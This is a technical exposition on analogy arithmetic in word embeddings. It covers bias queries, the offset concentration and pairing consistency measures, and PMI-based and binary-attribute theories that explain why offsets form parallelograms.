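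An answer of *doctor* is poor evidence that the vectors are free of bias, though. With the inputs allowed, the program also completes *man* : *king* :: *woman* : ? with *king*, and accuracy on the Google set falls from 74% to 21%. The algebra shows why. With vectors of length 1,

$$(a^*-a+b)\cdot a^* = 1+a^*\cdot b-a\cdot a^*,\qquad (a^*-a+b)\cdot b = 1+a^*\cdot b-a\cdot b,$$

so $a^*$ outranks $b$ whenever $a$ is more similar to $b$ than to $a^*$. *Man* and *woman* have similar vectors, which favours *doctor* over *woman* whatever the vectors contain about gender and medicine. Neither version of the query is a sound test for bias.

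Bolukbasi and colleagues also had a method that does not need anyone to choose *doctor* in advance. It takes only the pair *she* and *he*, and scores every pair of words $x$ and $y$ by

$$\cos(\textit{she}-\textit{he},\;x-y)\quad\text{if }\|x-y\|\le\delta,$$

and by zero otherwise, with $\delta=1$. This is PairDirection with a limit on distance, and for vectors of length 1 the limit requires $x$ and $y$ to have a cosine of at least 0.5. Ten crowd workers in the United States judged each of the 150 analogies that the method produced. At least half of the workers rated 72 of them appropriate, such as *queen* and *king*, and at least half rated 29 as reflecting a stereotype, such as *sewing* and *carpentry*.

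This method's answers depend on the vocabulary size and $\delta$. Nissim and colleagues gave it *man*, *doctor* and *woman* and looked for the fourth word. With the original settings, a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words and $\delta=1$, the answer is *midwife*. With 100,000 words it is *gynecologist*, which the original cutoff had excluded. With 10,000 words it is *nurse*, and lowering $\delta$ to 0.8 then changes it to *doctors*. There is no list of correct answers for tuning these settings.

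What people choose to report can matter even more. Nissim and colleagues examined a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues titled *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*. For the first version, Manzini and colleagues had run the query the wrong way round, so the program had actually matched *caucasian* with *criminal* and *black* with *police*. In a later version, Nissim and colleagues found that one of the reported words ranked about 7,172nd on average in the list of answers.

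Nissim and colleagues state that word embeddings contain human biases, and other evidence of bias does not depend on these queries. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how far each occupation's vector lies along the direction from *he* to *she*, without excluding any words. These positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically female or male the occupations are, and at 0.81 with the positions in a separate set of GloVe vectors. Embeddings can therefore have a consistent direction related to gender even where analogy queries give arbitrary answers.

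### True pairs against shuffled pairs

If 3CosAdd accuracy is a poor measure of regular offsets, we need a better one. Fournier and colleagues start by splitting the quantity that 3CosAdd maximises. Leaving out a factor for the vectors' lengths, the cosine between the target point and the right answer is

$$(b+o_a)\cdot b^* = b\cdot b^* + o_a\cdot o_b + o_a\cdot b.$$

The first term measures how similar $b$ and $b^*$ are. The second measures how well the two offsets agree, and is the only term directly relevant to whether the relation has a fixed direction. The third does not involve $b^*$. When each term was averaged within each BATS relation, the similarity of $b$ and $b^*$ was large. The agreement between offsets was almost always smaller, though positive for all 40 relations.

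Some similarity between $b$ and $b^*$ is expected if relations are vector offsets. If *France* and *Paris* differed only along a "capital of" direction, they would be alike in everything else. But many pairs of words are similar without having the relation being tested, so a score that depends mostly on similarity can be high even when the offset doesn't capture the relation.

Agreement between offsets can mislead too. *The Word Analogy Testing Caveat*, a 2018 paper by Natalie Schluter, raised a concern that Fournier and colleagues build on: training on word contexts may simply put words of the same class in the same region. Suppose that all countries lie around a point $m$ and all capitals around a point $n$. We can then write the vector for a country as $m+u_i$ and the vector for its capital as $n+v_i$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are what distinguish them from others of their class. The offset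 of a true pair is

$$(n-m)+(v_i-u_i).$$

If we pair a country with the wrong capital, the offset is $(n-m)+(v_j-u_i)$, which still contains $n-m$. When the two regions are far apart, the offsets from *France* to *Ottawa* and from *China* to *London* will be roughly parallel, even though neither city is the capital of the country it is paired with. For the offset to represent "capital of", $v_i$ must be close to $u_i$, so that whatever sets France apart from other countries also sets Paris apart from other capitals.

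Fournier and colleagues therefore use two measures. The offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of different pairs in a relation. For $N$ pairs,

$$\mathrm{OCS}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(o_i,o_j).$$

It is 1 if all the offsets are parallel, but it can be well above zero just because the two classes of words occupy different regions.

The pairing consistency score (PCS) corrects for this by comparing the offsets of true pairs with those of mismatched pairs. The first word of every pair stays in place, and the second words are shuffled so that no true pair remains. The PCS is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between two true offsets is larger than one between two shuffled offsets, averaged over 50 shuffles. A PCS of 0.5 means that the offsets of true pairs are no more parallel than those of mismatched pairs, and a PCS of 1 means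 that every true cosine is larger than every shuffled one.

The first three columns of numbers below are for the Google News word2vec vectors. The last column gives the lowest and highest PCS among six sets of embeddings, including GloVe and the starting embeddings of two transformers, BERT and GPT-2.

| Type | OCS, true pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | PCS | PCS, six embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
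| Inflectional | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 | 0.65–0.92 |
| Derivational | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 | 0.63–0.81 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 | 0.51–0.67 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 | 0.51–0.55 |

The PCS for true pairs is above chance for every type of relation, whereas sets of pairs that Fournier and colleagues deliberately mismatched stayed at 0.5. The vectors contain regular offsets that the standard test measures badly. These offsets are strong for inflectional relations, and shuffling the pairs removes well over half of their concentration. Derivational relations have weaker regularity, which is easy to miss with 3CosAdd because the right answers are often far away. Word2vec got only 16% of the derivational questions right in Fournier and colleagues' 3CosAdd test.

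Most of the apparent regularity of encyclopedic relations disappears when they are compared with shuffled pairs. Their offsets are more concentrated than those of derivational relations, but shuffling the pairs barely reduces the concentration, from 0.198 to 0.170, and pairing the second words with random first words gives 0.204. The vectors separate classes such as countries and capitals well, but the average PCS is only slightly above the chance level of 0.5, so they are not much better than chance at matching the two words of a pair, such as a country and its own capital. This average covers ten relations that differ widely in difficulty, so the country-capital relation may be much more consistent than the relation between animals and their shelters.

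The choice of measure also changes which embeddings score best. 3CosAdd answered 36% of the inflectional questions correctly with Numberbatch, a set of vectors built partly from a database of common-sense facts, and 69% with word2vec. But Numberbatch has the highest PCS of the six embeddings on all four types of relation, including 0.92 on inflectional relations.

Lexicographic relations have almost no shared direction in any of the embeddings. This is expected for synonyms, because the same offset would have to lead from *sofa* to *couch* and from *couch* to *sofa*, and only a zero offset could do both.

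## Explanations of the parallelogram from word co-occurrence counts

Levy and Goldberg's count vectors suggest that the regularity behind analogies comes from the text rather than the network, but they leave open which property of the counts produces it. Most explanations start from a link between skip-gram and pointwise mutual information (PMI), the quantity stored in those vectors.

### The table of PMI values behind skip-gram

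The table below gives invented counts for four words and four neighbours, with the PMI in brackets (using natural logarithms and keeping negative values).

| | he | she | throne | street | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 40 (0.47) | 10 (−0.92) | 10 (−0.69) | 40 (0.29) | 100 |
| woman | 10 (−0.92) | 40 (0.47) | 10 (−0.69) | 40 (0.29) | 100 |
| king | 20 (0.47) | 5 (−0.92) | 20 (0.69) | 5 (−1.10) | 50 |
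| queen | 5 (−0.92) | 20 (0.47) | 20 (0.69) | 5 (−1.10) | 50 |
| All | 75 | 75 | 60 | 90 | 300 |

*King* accounts for 50 of the 300 pairs and *throne* for 60, so chance predicts 300 × (50/300) × (60/300) = 10 pairs of *king* with *throne*. The table has 20, twice as many, which gives a PMI of log 2 = 0.69. We can also write PMI as

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c)},$$

which shows that the frequency of $w$ itself makes no difference. *Man* is twice as common as *king* here, but both have a PMI of 0.47 with *he*, because *he* makes up 40% of the neighbours of each.

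Skip-gram never calculates a PMI. But in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg showed that negative sampling pushes the dot products of its vectors towards PMI values. Take one word $w$ and one neighbour $c$, and write $x$ for the dot product $v'_c\cdot v_w$. If the text contains $n(w,c)$ pairs of the two and $n(w)$ pairs with $w$ in total, the program also draws $c$ as a random word for $w$ about $k\,n(w)\,p(c)$ times. The part of the objective that depends on $x$ is then

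$$n(w,c)\log\sigma(x)+k\,n(w)\,p(c)\log\sigma(-x).$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $n(w,c)\,\sigma(-x)=k\,n(w)\,p(c)\,\sigma(x)$. Since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=e^x$, the best value of the dot product is

$$v'_c\cdot v_w=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k.$$

If this held for every pair, the word vectors and neighbour vectors would form two matrices whose product is the table of PMI values, each lowered by $\log k$. Skip-gram therefore implicitly factorises a shifted PMI matrix.

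In practice the factorisation is only approximate. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, points out that an exact factorisation needs as many dimensions as the matrix has independent rows, typically one for each word in the vocabulary. With 100,000 words, the matrix has ten billion entries, which two sets of 300-dimensional vectors approximate using only 60 million numbers. Word pairs that never occur together are also a problem, because their PMI is minus infinity.

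The derivation also assumes that the program draws random words in proportion to their frequency, although word2vec uses the frequency raised to the power 3/4. This difference matters little for analogies, because it adds a term to $x$ that depends only on $c$, and this term cancels, as $\log k$ does, when we subtract one word's values from another's.

### Ratios of co-occurrence probabilities

GloVe's developers, Pennington, Socher and Manning, suggested in 2014 that a relation between two words shows up in ratios of probabilities. In the invented table, *throne* makes up 40% of the neighbours of *king* and 10% of those of *man*, a ratio of 4. The ratio is 1/4 for *street*, and 1 for both *he* and *she*, which do not help to tell a king from a man. *Queen* and *woman* have the same four ratios. Pennington and colleagues conjectured that an analogy corresponds to this kind of match, with

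$$\frac{p(c\mid \textit{king})}{p(c\mid \textit{man})}\approx\frac{p(c\mid \textit{queen})}{p(c\mid \textit{woman})}\quad\text{for every neighbour }c.$$

They had no proof, but Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, later gave one for the case where the factorisation and the match are both exact. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences of PMI values:

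$$\mathrm{PMI}(\textit{king},c)-\mathrm{PMI}(\textit{man},c)=\mathrm{PMI}(\textit{queen},c)-\mathrm{PMI}(\textit{woman},c).$$

Now replace each PMI with $v'_c\cdot v_w+\log k$. The $\log k$ terms cancel, leaving

$$v'_c\cdot\big[(v_{king}-v_{man})-(v_{queen}-v_{woman})\big]=0.$$

The vector in square brackets is perpendicular to the neighbour vector of every word in the vocabulary. If those neighbour vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so *king* − *man* equals *queen* − *woman*. Each step also works in reverse, so an exact parallelogram implies equal ratios.

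This leaves open why the ratios would match in real text. They match in the invented table because the numbers were chosen that way, but in real text they would have to match for tens of thousands of neighbouring words. *Queen* is also the name of a rock band and a kind of bee, so the *queen*-to-*woman* ratios for *guitar* and *hive* should be much higher than the *king*-to-*man* ratios. Later work either derives the link with PMI from a model of how text is generated or looks for conditions on the counts that might be easier to justify.

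### A random walk over topics

Exact factorisation needs a vast number of dimensions, so it does not explain why a few hundred are enough to reproduce PMI values reasonably well. Arora and colleagues proposed an explanation in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2016). They model a text as the product of a slowly changing topic, represented by a vector $g$ of length 1 that takes a random walk. At each step, the model produces a word with probability

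$$p(w\mid g)=\frac{e^{v_w\cdot g}}{Z_g},$$

where $Z_g$ is the sum of $e^{v_u\cdot g}$ over all words $u$. Words whose vectors point in the direction of the current topic are the most likely.

The crucial step depends on assuming that the word vectors spread evenly in all directions. Every topic then has about the same mix of near and distant words, so $Z_g$ is nearly the same for all topics and we can treat it as a constant $Z$. Averaging $e^{v\cdot g}$ over all directions of $g$ gives approximately $e^{\|v\|^2/2D}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. The topic barely moves between two nearby words, so both depend on the same $g$, and

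$$\log p(w,u)\approx\frac{\|v_w+v_u\|^2}{2D}-2\log Z,\qquad \log p(w)\approx\frac{\|v_w\|^2}{2D}-\log Z.$$

Subtracting $\log p(w)$ and $\log p(u)$ from $\log p(w,u)$ leaves

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,u)\approx\frac{v_w\cdot v_u}{D}.$$

In this model, PMI is a scaled dot product even with few dimensions, and analogies follow from the ratio argument.

However, Mimno and Thompson found in 2017 that skip-gram vectors point in roughly the same direction rather than spreading evenly. The model also implies that the squared length of a word's vector rises linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency, but according to Allen, this is not true of skip-gram or GloVe.

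The model also conflicts with real text because it gives each word only one vector. A word's PMI with itself is then $\|v_w\|^2/D$, which cannot be negative, so every word would have to occur near itself at least as often as chance predicts. Allen notes that some words in real corpora have a negative PMI with themselves. Skip-gram can represent these negative values because it has two vectors per word.

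### Analogies as paraphrases

Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney started from vector addition instead of subtraction. In *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity* (2017), they call a word a paraphrase of a set of words if it has the same distribution of neighbours as the whole set. For instance, if *king* paraphrases {*man*, *royal*}, the words that tend to occur near *king* are those that tend to occur where *man* and *royal* appear together.

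To see when a paraphrase becomes a sum of vectors, suppose that $w_1$ and $w_2$ occur independently of each other once we know that $c$ is nearby. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(c\mid w_1,w_2)\;\propto\;\frac{p(c\mid w_1)\,p(c\mid w_2)}{p(c)}.$$

Suppose also that skip-gram learns $p(c\mid w)\propto e^{v'_c\cdot v_w}$, as its original training method was meant to, and that all words are equally common. Then $p(c)$ is constant, and the right-hand side is proportional to $e^{v'_c\cdot(v_1+v_2)}$. This is the distribution for a word with the vector $v_1+v_2$, so a word that paraphrases the pair should have that vector. If *king* paraphrases {*man*, *royal*} and *queen* paraphrases {*woman*, *royal*}, the offsets *king* − *man* and *queen* − *woman* both equal the vector for *royal*.

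But words are far from equally common. Their frequencies follow Zipf's law fairly well, and under that law the most common word is about 1,000 times as frequent as the 1,000th, so dividing by $p(c)$ changes the distribution enormously. The paper's title refers to this gap by subtracting "Zipf" and adding "Uniform". Negative sampling also violates the assumption about what skip-gram learns, because it leads to PMI, not $p(c\mid w)$.

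PMI turns out to help here, because it already includes the division by $p(c)$. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, used this to drop the assumption of equal frequencies. They also kept the dependence between words as explicit error terms instead of assuming it away. For a set of words $S$ and any neighbour $c$, the definitions of the probabilities give

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid S)}{p(c)}=\sum_{w\in S}\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)+\sigma^S_c-\tau^S,$$

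with

$$\sigma^S_c=\log\frac{p(S\mid c)}{\prod_{w\in S}p(w\mid c)},\qquad \tau^S=\log\frac{p(S)}{\prod_{w\in S}p(w)}.$$

The term $\tau^S$ is zero if the words in $S$ occur independently of each other, and $\sigma^S_c$ is zero if they do so when $c$ is nearby. ($\sigma$ is no longer the function used in training.)

For an analogy, let $S$ be {*king*, *woman*} and $S^*$ be {*queen*, *man*}. Subtracting the equation for $S$ from the one for $S^*$ gives

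$$\big[\mathrm{PMI}(\textit{queen},c)-\mathrm{PMI}(\textit{woman},c)\big]-\big[\mathrm{PMI}(\textit{king},c)-\mathrm{PMI}(\textit{man},c)\big]=\rho_c+(\sigma^S_c-\sigma^{S^*}_c)-(\tau^S-\tau^{S^*}),$$

$$\rho_c=\log\frac{p(c\mid\textit{queen},\textit{man})}{p(c\mid\textit{king},\textit{woman})}.$$

The left-hand side is zero for every $c$ if the four rows of PMI values form an exact parallelogram. On the right, $\rho_c$ is the paraphrase error, which is small if *queen* and *man* together have the same neighbours as *king* and *woman* together. The remaining terms are the dependence error, and they largely cancel if *queen* and *man* depend on each other in much the same way as *king* and *woman* do.

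Allen and Hospedales define an analogy as a shared transformation, in which adding and removing the same context words should turn *man* into *king* and *woman* into *queen*. They prove that this definition reduces to the paraphrase between the two pairs. They assume that the mapping from PMI values to embeddings approximately preserves addition. They also assume that any small set of words $S$ occurs together somewhere in the text, since otherwise $p(S)$ is zero and the error terms are undefined.

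The equation is an identity, so it holds for any four words, even unrelated ones. It explains analogies only with the added claim that the paraphrase error is small for true analogies. Allen and Hospedales illustrate the decomposition with *king* − *man* + *woman* and report that the errors add up to the smallest total for *queen*. This is weak support, because the total is by definition the gap between the target point and the candidate word, so the nearest word, here *queen*, always has the smallest total.

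### Testing the paraphrases on real text

Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, measured the separate terms. They counted words and trained skip-gram vectors on text8, a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia. To get as close as possible to a plain factorisation of PMI, they used 500 dimensions, drew one random word per pair in proportion to its unadjusted frequency, and kept all occurrences of common words.

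They first checked whether a linear map can predict embeddings from PMI values. For each of the 10,000 most frequent words, they compared the trained vector with the map's prediction. The average correlation was 0.64, and *king* had one of the highest at 0.83. They accepted that the relationship might be linear enough for the theory.

The error terms did much worse. Of the word sets needed for the analogies in BATS, such as {*king*, *woman*}, only 16% occurred together within a window of five words. The paraphrase error is undefined for the rest. The skip-gram vectors were trained on the same text with the same window, yet they performed as well on BATS as expected.

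Fournier and Dunbar calculated the terms for every possible neighbour where they were defined, then measured the length of the resulting vectors. The paraphrase error was smaller than the dependence error in all 30 BATS relations they report, with lengths of 97 to 432 compared with 514 to 1,302.

To judge whether the paraphrase error was small enough to matter, they compared it with the error for other pairs. The 10,000 most frequent words give 100 million pairs. If paraphrasing explains why analogies succeed, {*queen*, *man*} should be one of the pairs closest to {*king*, *woman*}. But the right pair's average rank among them was in the millions for almost every relation, from about 0.7 million for the best to 52 million for the worst. For countries and capitals, one of the easiest relations for 3CosAdd, the median rank was 2.1 million.

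A rank of 2.1 million out of 100 million is still in the closest 3%, so the pairs may well be related. But the analogy test requires the right word to rank above every other word in the vocabulary, and a paraphrase relation this loose cannot identify it. The test keeps *man* fixed and varies only the other word, which leaves far fewer competitors. However, the right pair still ranked very low when Fournier and Dunbar limited the comparison to pairs that contain at least one of the right words. They conclude that paraphrases do not explain success on the analogy test. They add that explaining 3CosAdd scores would be of limited value anyway, because the scores measure regular offsets poorly.

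The closest thing to a defence is Allen's warning, in his thesis, that calculating the error terms is problematic because they depend on how often three words occur together, and such counts are sparse and prone to sampling error. This is a fair objection to exact ranks from a corpus as small as text8. A much larger corpus might give a smaller paraphrase error, but until someone shows this, there is no good evidence that the error is small.

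A deeper difficulty is that a parallelogram can arise even when the paraphrase error is large, provided that the dependence error offsets it. The left-hand side of the identity contains only counts of two words at a time, and the counts of three words in $\rho_c$ and the $\sigma$ terms cancel. Skip-gram's training also uses only counts of two words at a time, so nothing in it favours keeping each error small.

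Allen also acknowledges that the theory does not explain why 3CosAdd has to exclude the input words, or why it works much better for some types of relation than others. He suggests that some analogies may not fit the definition based on word transformations.

### Distances from co-occurrence counts

Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid three-word counts by describing a parallelogram through the lengths of its sides. They use a quantity called co-occurrence shifted PMI,

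$$\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y)=\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)+\log p(x,y)=\log\big[p(x\mid y)\,p(y\mid x)\big],$$

which is high when each of the two words often occurs near the other.

Their derivation links this quantity to distance. Suppose that every neighbour vector is a scaled copy of the same word's embedding, $v'_w=\lambda v_w$, and that the factorisation is exact. Expanding the squared distance between two words then gives

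$$\lambda\|v_x-v_y\|^2=\mathrm{PMI}(x,x)+\mathrm{PMI}(y,y)-2\,\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=-\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y)+\log\big[p(x\mid x)\,p(y\mid y)\big].$$

If every word has the same probability of occurring again near itself, the last term is constant, and the squared distance falls linearly as csPMI rises. Equal sides therefore correspond to equal csPMI values. According to their theorem, a set of word pairs has a common offset exactly when csPMI is the same within every pair, csPMI between the first words of any two pairs equals csPMI between their second words, and the vectors of those four words lie in a plane.

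These conditions are necessary but not quite sufficient. For example, one word pair could lie at (0,0) and (3,1) and another at (1,1) and (4,0). Both offsets have length √10, the first words are √2 apart, as are the second words, and all four points lie in a plane. But the offsets are (3,1) and (3,−1), so the points form a crossed quadrilateral instead of a parallelogram.

The assumptions are also unrealistic. Exact factorisation is impossible with a few hundred dimensions. Scaled copies would again require every word to have a non-negative PMI with itself, or a PMI of at least $\log k$ if the shift is included. Allen calls the assumption about repetition clearly false in general, because it means every word recurs within the window at the same rate. He also objects that csPMI has no evident meaning, and that assuming four rows of PMI values lie in a plane leaves out much of what needs explaining.

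A revised version of *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* states its assumptions and defends them as idealisations that need not hold exactly to be explanatory. Among words that occur near themselves in Wikipedia, the probability of doing so had a correlation of 0.83 with overall word frequency. The theory predicts a perfect correlation between squared distance and negative csPMI, but the measured correlation was 0.50.

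Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested whether relations with more uniform csPMI values are easier for 3CosAdd. They calculated the mean and variance of csPMI for each of the 14 relations in the Google set, six of which appear in the table.

| Relation | Mean csPMI | Variance of csPMI | Median co-occurrences per pair | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | −9.8 | 0.35 | 3,436.5 | 95 |
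| Nationality adjective | −10.7 | 1.65 | 3,147 | 92 |
| Plural noun | −11.8 | 0.59 | 342.5 | 88 |
| Past tense | −14.8 | 1.02 | 444 | 65 |
| Opposite | −15.6 | 3.00 | 49 | 55 |
| Currency | −15.9 | 4.01 | 19 | 9 |

Across all 14 relations, accuracy had a correlation of −0.70 with the variance, as the theory predicts. But accuracy also had a correlation of 0.68 with mean csPMI. In this theory, a high mean csPMI means that the two words of each pair are close together, and 3CosAdd does well on close pairs whether or not their offsets agree. The result is about as consistent with nearness as with regular offsets. Frequency also complicates the result, because rare pairs have less reliable csPMI values and less accurate vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the score for currencies was low because countries and their currencies seldom occur together.

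*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), which models words as bundles of attributes, reports that linear analogies persist even when the training data no longer includes the word pairs that exemplify them, such as *man* and *woman*. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the offset's length depends on how often the two words of a pair co-occur. The regularity must then come largely from the other words that appear around each member of the pair, as in the ratio argument.

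### Parallel lines instead of parallelograms

All these theories are meant to explain equal offsets, although the offsets in real embeddings differ in both length and direction. In *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, Ri, Lee and Verma (2023) set out to explain why the two offsets are parallel. This is a weaker property, since it only requires the four words to form a trapezoid.

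Their model moves words that occur together closer and pushes other words apart. For a word $w$, a neighbour $c$ and a word $n$ that never occurs near $w$, training reduces

$$\max\big(0,\;m-\hat v_w\cdot\hat v_c+\hat v_w\cdot\hat v_n\big),$$

where the hats denote vectors scaled to length 1 and $m$ is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once $w$ is more similar to $c$ than to $n$ by at least $m$. Unlike skip-gram, the model has only one vector per word. Ri and colleagues argue that skip-gram and GloVe also combine a pull between words that share contexts with a push between words that do not.

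They derive that the best vector for a word is, up to a scaling factor $s_w$, the average of its neighbours' vectors minus the average $\bar v$ of all word vectors:

$$v_w=s_w\Big(\sum_c p(c\mid w)\,\hat v_c-\bar v\Big).$$

If the scaling is the same for the words involved, $\bar v$ cancels when we subtract one word from another. What remains depends only on the differences between their neighbour probabilities. Suppose that, for some number $\zeta$ and every neighbour $c$,

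$$p(c\mid\textit{king})-p(c\mid\textit{man})=\zeta\,\big[p(c\mid\textit{queen})-p(c\mid\textit{woman})\big].$$

Then *king* − *man* is $\zeta$ times *queen* − *woman*, so the offsets are parallel, and the four word vectors form a parallelogram if $\zeta=1$. In the invented table, the share of *throne* rises by 30 percentage points from *man* to *king* and from *woman* to *queen*, while the share of *street* falls by 30 points, so $\zeta$ is 1. If the changes from *woman* to *queen* were 15 points, $\zeta$ would be 2 and the vectors would form a trapezoid.

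Ri and colleagues trained this model on Wikipedia, along with skip-gram and GloVe, and compared all three on BATS. The model's pairing consistency score was 0.677, compared with 0.675 for skip-gram and 0.667 for GloVe. On a measure of how well offsets align, it scored 0.469, compared with 0.433 for skip-gram and 0.423 for GloVe. It trained in 35 minutes, while skip-gram took about 29 hours. A pull and a push are therefore enough to produce this much regularity, though Ri and colleagues leave open whether they are necessary.

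They also tested the condition directly on the counts. For each analogy, they calculated the cosine between the two lists of differences in neighbour probabilities, which is 1 or −1 if $\zeta$ exists. The cosines were clearly higher for true analogies than for shuffled pairs or random words. The cosine was 0.99 for *prevent* : *preventing* :: *follow* : *following*, but 0.0004 for *guitar* : *string* :: *church* : *altar*.

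Among analogies with an absolute cosine of at least 0.9, they estimated $\zeta$ from the relative lengths of the two lists. When $\zeta$ was within 5% of 1, the right word was nearest to the parallelogram's missing corner in 137 of 210 cases (65%), compared with 27% for all analogies. When $\zeta$ was further from 1, they looked for the word that made the two offsets most nearly parallel, and found the right one in 619 of 774 cases (80%).

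The theory works well for these 984 analogies, but BATS has 98,000 questions, so few real analogies seem to come close to meeting the condition. Most must depend on looser similarities between the counts, which is consistent with the offsets in real embeddings usually being far from parallel.

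## A model of words as bundles of binary attributes

The ratio argument does not explain why the neighbours of *king* and *man* should differ in the same proportions as those of *queen* and *woman*. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Daniel Korchinski and colleagues derive this equality. They assume that a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and that each attribute, independently of the others, affects which words occur nearby.

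They set out to explain four observations about the co-occurrence ratio

$$M(i,j)=\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)},$$

whose logarithm is the PMI:

- The top eigenvectors of $M$ already separate words by aspects of meaning, and embeddings built from them support analogies.
- Analogies become more accurate as the embeddings gain dimensions, and then accuracy levels off.
- Embeddings built from $\log M$ do better than embeddings built from $M$.
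- Analogies persist even without the relation's own word pairs in the data, as Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos found in 2020.

An eigenvector of $M$ has one entry for each word, and multiplying it by $M$ only rescales it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. $K$-dimensional embeddings use the $K$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled to a length equal to the square root of its eigenvalue. A word's vector consists of its entries in these $K$ scaled eigenvectors. The dot products of these vectors approximate $M$ as closely as $K$ dimensions allow.

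### Royalty and gender

Suppose there are $d$ attributes, and write $x_{ik}$ for the value of attribute $k$ in word $i$, which is +1 or −1. In the basic model every one of the $2^d$ combinations is a word. If both values of each attribute are equally common, the model is

$$M(i,j)=\prod_{k=1}^{d}\big(1+s_k\,x_{ik}\,x_{jk}\big),$$

where the strength $s_k$ lies between 0 and 1. Sharing attribute $k$ multiplies the ratio by $1+s_k$, and differing in it multiplies the ratio by $1-s_k$.

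Two attributes are enough for one analogy. Suppose royalty has strength 0.6 and gender has strength 0.2 (invented values). *King* and *queen* share royalty but not gender, so they occur together 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as chance predicts.

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| woman | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| king | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
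| queen | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

Dividing *king*'s row by *man*'s gives 1/4 for the two common words and 4 for the two royal ones. Dividing *queen*'s row by *woman*'s gives the same ratios, as the earlier theories require. This match follows directly from the assumption that the attributes are independent. The model adds an account of which directions an embedding contains, and in what order.

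Write $r$ and $g$ for one word's royalty and gender, and $r'$ and $g'$ for the other's. Multiplying out the product gives

$$M=1+s_1\,rr'+s_2\,gg'+s_1s_2\,(rg)(r'g').$$

Each of the four terms contributes one eigenvector. The table lists these eigenvectors, up to scale, with their eigenvalues in $M$ and $\log M$.

| Eigenvector | man | woman | king | queen | $M$ | $\log M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
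| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −0.97 |
| Royalty | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.77 |
| Gender | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Product | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0 |

Embeddings built from the top two eigenvectors of $M$ encode royalty but not gender, so *king* and *queen* are at the same point and the analogy has no unique answer. Adding the third eigenvector separates them, and *king* − *man* + *woman* then equals *queen* exactly.

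With a fourth dimension, the four words no longer form a parallelogram. In the product direction, *king* − *man* + *woman* comes to −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, whereas *queen* is at +1. After scaling, the target point is 1.39 from *queen* and 1.13 from *king*, so a search that allows the input words returns *king*. *Queen* would still be nearest if both strengths were below one third.

### Why the logarithm helps

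The logarithm turns the product over attributes into a sum. For an attribute with equally common values,

$$\log(1+s\,xx')=\delta+\gamma\,xx',\qquad \delta=\tfrac12\log(1-s^2),\quad \gamma=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+s}{1-s}.$$

We can check this by setting $xx'$ to 1 and then to −1. Adding up the attributes gives

$$\log M(i,j)=\sum_k\delta_k+\sum_k\gamma_k\,x_{ik}\,x_{jk}.$$

No term in $\log M$ combines two attributes, so the product direction has eigenvalue zero. $M$ can have as many as $2^d$ nonzero eigenvalues, but $\log M$ has at most $d+1$. Every coordinate of an embedding built from the corresponding eigenvectors of $\log M$ is a weighted sum of the word's attributes plus a constant. If the attributes of four words form a parallelogram, their embeddings must too, whatever the strengths of the attributes. The same holds when one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, as when royal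 words are rarer than non-royal ones, because this only adds terms to the logarithm that depend on a single word's attribute.

This accounts for the first three observations. In $M$, the eigenvalue of a single attribute is proportional to its strength, and the eigenvalue of a combination is proportional to the product of the strengths. Since strengths are below 1, a combination always has a smaller eigenvalue than the attributes it combines, and the top eigenvectors are individual attributes. Each further dimension adds an attribute and makes more analogies solvable.

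Accuracy with $\log M$ levels off once the embeddings include all the attributes. Embeddings from $M$ also include combinations of attributes, which can come before some of the individual attributes. If three attributes have strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the combination of the first two has a strength of 0.56 and comes before the third attribute. Embeddings from $M$ therefore give nearly perfect analogies only if the strengths are small and similar and the embeddings stop at $d+1$ dimensions.

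### Removed pairs, noise and missing words

With eight attributes, the model has 256 words. Each word has one partner that differs from it only in gender, so removing all such pairs changes only one of the 256 entries in each row of the co-occurrence matrix. *Queen* still occurs more often with every other feminine word than with that word's masculine counterpart, and the gender direction remains. In Korchinski and colleagues' simulations, analogies involving the affected attribute reach perfect accuracy at $K=d$, like the others. Those involving the affected attribute fail only in much larger embeddings, which include small spurious directions created by the removal.

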